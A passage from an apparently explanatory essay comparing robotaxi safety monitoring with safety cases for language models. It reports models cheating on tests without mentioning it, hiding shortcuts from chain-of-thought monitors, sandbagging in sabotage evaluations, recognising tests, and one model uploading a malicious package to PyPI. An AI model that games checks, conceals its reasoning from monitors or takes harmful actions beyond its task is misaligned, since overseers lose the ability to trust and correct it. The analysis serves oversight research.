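Waymo described the freeway episodes as largely isolated incidents, according to Potter, and reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closures. The DMV called them recurring and an "imminent hazard", because construction workers were present in the zones. The agency noted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective actions. The DMV has the better argument, because Waymo had treated the problem as solved in July and its crash comparison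 for surface streets could not support that judgement. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections are effective, so installing an update will not be enough.

### What growth makes easier and harder

Fleet growth mainly helps meet one of the five conditions for relying on a monitored assumption, that violations can be observed. A large fleet soon collects enough data to show that a rate has changed, and it encounters rare situations that a pilot program would probably miss. Fleet size helps less with assumptions about the fleet as a whole, such as staff capacity, because years of normal operation may not test them.

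A larger fleet also produces warnings sooner, but not necessarily after fewer dangerous events. If a fault causes 100 near misses for every injury, that ratio is the same for 100 cars as for 3,000, and the larger fleet has both near misses and injuries more often.

This makes the speed of the response more important. In the earlier camera example, the company took a week to act after the alarm. With 3,000 cars, it would have to act within six hours to expose no more pedestrians than the 100-car pilot did in that week.

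Engineers can rarely diagnose a fault, correct it and test the correction in six hours, so the operator of a large fleet needs temporary restrictions it can impose at once. Waymo restricted operations in risky places and weather on 20 April 2026, the same day one of its cars drove into floodwater, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Even so, CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Texas and Georgia in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. A quick restriction also has to be broad enough, so a company that doesn't yet know the cause should start with a wide one and narrow it as evidence comes in.

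Keeping the monitor independent of what it monitors also becomes harder. In a pilot, remote staff can attend to each car separately, so they are a real backup for the software. In a large fleet, thousands of cars share the same software and staff, so one event can disrupt the software in many cars and overload the staff at the same time. The company can restore some independence by giving each car a way to leave the road safely without remote help, and by reserving some remote staff for cars outside the affected area.

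## Language models: safety arguments that depend on reading the model's reasoning

Large language models such as Claude and Gemini can share faults across copies, as a robotaxi fleet can, but on a larger scale because millions of people may use the same model. Developers also can't list in advance everything people will ask a model to do. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code. Researchers have adapted safety cases to these models, and developers have begun to publish similar documents.

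### Indicators for a claim about hacking

The method came directly from self-driving. Carmen Cârlan, who had developed the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework with Wagner, proposed it with several colleagues in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024). Their system links statements in the safety argument to the developer's records, so that software can detect when the two no longer match. It also includes safety performance indicators, which UL 4600 recommends.

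They demonstrate the system on a published template for arguing that a model can't help much with cyberattacks:

1. Claim: the model's hacking abilities don't pose an unacceptable risk.
2. Risk models: the ways in which the model could help an attacker.
3. Proxy tasks: tests that stand in for the difficult steps of such attacks.
4. Evidence: the model's results on these tests, under stated conditions.

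Suppose the safety case requires the model to solve fewer than 10% of the hardest tasks, and it solved 4% before release (these figures are invented). Six months later, better software tools for such agents appear. The developer repeats the tests with them, and the same model solves 12%, so the indicator has crossed its threshold. Software marks the claims that relied on the old result, and staff decide whether to add safeguards, limit access or withdraw the model.

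The revision is only semi-automated, because people still have to judge whether the argument holds. A review prompted by an indicator also can't undo an attack that has already happened. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the first version of the argument has to be right, especially where the possible harm is severe.

It is getting harder for developers to argue that their models are unable to cause serious harm. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that in October 2026 Google could not rule out that this model, without safeguards, was approaching Google's threshold for giving significant help to cyberattackers. A developer in that position has to rely more on safeguards, evidence about how the model behaves, and detecting misbehavior.

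### Anthropic's claim that its model can't cover its tracks

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers can have a second model read this text and raise an alarm. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, OpenAI (2025) reported that models often state plainly that they intend to cheat on a task. This monitoring relies on the assumption that the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

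Anthropic (2025) made a version of this assumption explicit in its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the model Claude Opus 4. The report concerns harmful actions that the model might take by itself and that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic calls it a risk report because it describes the existing risk without arguing that the risk is below a level set in advance. In other respects it closely resembles a safety case, and it rests on three main claims:

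- Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The second claim matters most for monitoring, since Anthropic uses it to argue that the model is unlikely to undermine its tests and monitors systematically. Part of the evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model an innocent main task and a harmful side task to complete without alerting a monitor. With extended reasoning on, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task. In another test, Anthropic told the model to do deliberately poor work on machine-learning research. It generally either did adequate work or sabotaged the task so obviously that a weaker model could catch it.

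Anthropic was not confident that these tests had shown the model's full ability, and thought that better prompts might noticeably improve its results. That makes the claim an aggressive assumption, which Anthropic supports with monitoring. Software reviews its staff's use of Claude for coding, and other checks cover proposed code changes and security. Anthropic expects that a model this unreliable would fail visibly if it often attempted sabotage, and that staff would then notice and revise the assessment. This is less reassuring about harm from a single action, which may leave no pattern to notice.

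Anthropic decided that the report's argument covered the next version, Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. During the review, those two newer models had shown signs of recognising tests.

Later reports are more cautious. The first claim about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and the report's listed limitations include the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than believed. The wording differs too much for a strict comparison, but "unlikely" leaves more doubt than "not capable". Between the earlier report and this one, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, it corrected the update to clarify that attempts to find weaknesses in its monitoring system had covered one key component, not the whole system. A reader who relied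 on the first version could easily have trusted the monitors too much.

Outsiders have had limited means of checking such claims. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted draft of the pilot report, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Reviewers who work only from a document can test its argument but can't run the monitors themselves. Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms of future reviews to differ.

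### A penalty in the wrong place

Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. Developers would like to penalise these shortcuts.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published on 13 October 2026, describes a training run in which such a penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

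Google's percentages allow a rough calculation if they all refer to the same tasks and the model either discussed or didn't mention each shortcut it took. For every 1,000 shortcuts before the penalty, the numbers would be:

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed openly | 888 | 346 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 198 |
| Total | 1,000 | 544 |

On these assumptions, an indicator that counted openly discussed shortcuts would show a 61% fall when shortcuts had actually fallen by 46%. Shortcuts that a monitor could not find in the reasoning would have increased by more than 75%. If the assumptions are wrong, the model may not have taken fewer shortcuts.

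The indicator improved because the penalty was applied to the text. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training reinforces both in the same way. The less the model writes about its shortcuts, the less the text shows whether it is taking fewer of them. This can happen without the model planning to deceive, because training made the sentences that the monitor relied on less likely.

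A developer's own training process can change the behaviour that it monitors in a language model, possibly without anyone intending it. Similarly, Uber's safety drivers could learn what their supervisors checked and change that behaviour first. Fog doesn't change in response to monitoring, so if a car company counts fewer pedestrians missed by a camera in fog, the camera at least recorded fewer misses in the fog it met.

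OpenAI had warned of this 19 months earlier. When it penalised "bad thoughts" in training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models concealed their intent. It advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning, and to have a separate model tidy up the text if users would see it. According to thezvi, Google similarly avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

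Anthropic's experience shows that rules of this kind are hard to keep. In the 2025 report, Anthropic acknowledged that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and said it had moved away from this in newer models. Yet thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the exposure of reasoning to grading among the problems Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. According to a news summary on the investment platform Webull, this exposure affected at least 2.7% of training episodes for two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and new controls should reduce it to below 0.1%.

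### Indicators that training doesn't distort

That 0.1% target suggests a better indicator: the number of episodes in which reasoning affected the score. This count measures a cause of unreadable reasoning, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes. In a run of a million episodes, 2.7% is 27,000, and the target is fewer than 1,000. Developers can set an alarm on the count and stop the run before the model has changed much. Nobody has established how much exposure is harmless, though, so 0.1% is a sensible limit on a known danger but doesn't guarantee readable reasoning.

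A second indicator could compare what the model wrote with what it did. Google could report the share of unmentioned shortcuts only because it could recognise shortcuts without relying on the model to mention them. Suppose a developer's checks of actions and results find 200 shortcuts in each version of a model. The model's reasoning would omit about 22 of them before the penalty and about 73 after it. An alarm set at 35 omissions would go off falsely less than 1% of the time and would almost certainly detect a change as large as Google's. Like the meta-SPIs proposed for cars, this check monitors whether another indicator still works.

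The comparison misses any shortcut that neither the actions nor the reasoning reveal, just as a comparison of three sensors misses a pedestrian that none of them detects. The developer would have to keep the result out of training, or the comparison could lose its value too.

The assumption can also fail without a misplaced penalty. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each. All five cheated, often without discussing it in their reasoning, and some wrote hardly anything about the step in question. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

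AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. The problem for a safety case is the same either way, because a short text that doesn't mention cheating is weak evidence that none occurred. Monitoring reasoning is still useful when the reasoning does reveal something, and Google considers it one of its most effective techniques. Thezvi adds that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and that the model does worse on hard tasks when it evades such monitoring. This gives some protection on tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing down its reasoning, but that protection will shrink as models become able to do more without writing it down.

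### Models that suspect a test

AISI calls a system "monitorable" to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how monitorability might change (*Loss of Oversight*). AISI then tracked the relevant properties in new models before their release. On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

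One worrying result is that some models say in their reasoning that they might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did this in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. For Mythos Preview, released in April, Anthropic's own figure was about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show a trend.

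When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety because the behaviour may depend on that suspicion. In one passage that thezvi quotes, Gemini 4 Argon rejects a harmful action in its reasoning because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. The model did the right thing, but this reason is strongest when researchers are watching.

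The strictest response would be to count only tests in which the model voiced no suspicion. The table shows what would remain of 1,000 failure-free test scenarios under that rule.

| Scenarios with suspicion | Scenarios that still count | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | Above about 1 in 330 |
| 29% | 710 | Above about 1 in 240 |
| 96% | 40 | Above about 1 in 14 |

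This is probably too harsh, since a model that suspects a test may well behave the same way when it doesn't suspect one. But 40 scenarios are too few to establish that. A model that failed in 1% of cases where it didn't suspect a test would have a 67% chance of passing all 40.

The count also depends on readable reasoning. If training made a model less likely to write about tests, its measured suspicion would fall and the evidence would look stronger, even if the model still distinguished tests from real use. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand their monitoring better, than researchers believe.

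This is a harder version of the winter-to-summer problem. A robotaxi company can compare light, rain and traffic between the seasons. A model's developer has to argue that the model is no worse outside the tests, and passing more tests can't settle this because the model may change its behavior in response to being tested.

A monitor that accepts a model's written reasoning can also mistake a real attack for a harmless exercise. This would have happened in an incident that Anthropic investigated, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, but its surroundings showed clearly that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the record to make the real setting more obvious, the model still took offensive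 actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that control should depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. This is close to what Koopman recommends for cars. However, staged deployment helps only if the monitors can detect misbehaviour, so it can't make up for unreadable reasoning unless the developer has monitors that don't rely on that reasoning.

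### Reading internal activity instead

One alternative is to read the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic has trained pairs of models to do this. The first model describes a list of numbers in words, and the second tries to rebuild the list from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the list accurately, which encourages the first model to include more of the information in its description.

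Anthropic uses the method in testing before release. Its researchers also found that AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with these descriptions than with the alternatives. The method is attractive for a safety case mainly because it can detect something the model never writes. Its weakness is that the score measures how accurate the reconstruction is, so a description can score well and still mislead a human reader about what the numbers mean.

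In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team would focus on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months, because fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text were more promising, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

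A second monitor can still help a great deal if it misses different cases from the first. Suppose the written reasoning leaves out 36% of shortcuts, as in Google's run, and an internal monitor misses half of all shortcuts. If the two fail independently, 18% of shortcuts escape both. If the internal monitor misses every shortcut that the reasoning leaves out, the figure stays at 36%. Developers can find out which case is closer to the truth by testing both methods on misbehaviour they have confirmed by other means. They would have to repeat the comparison after each round of training, since training may change what the model writes and what a monitor can detect in its internal activity.
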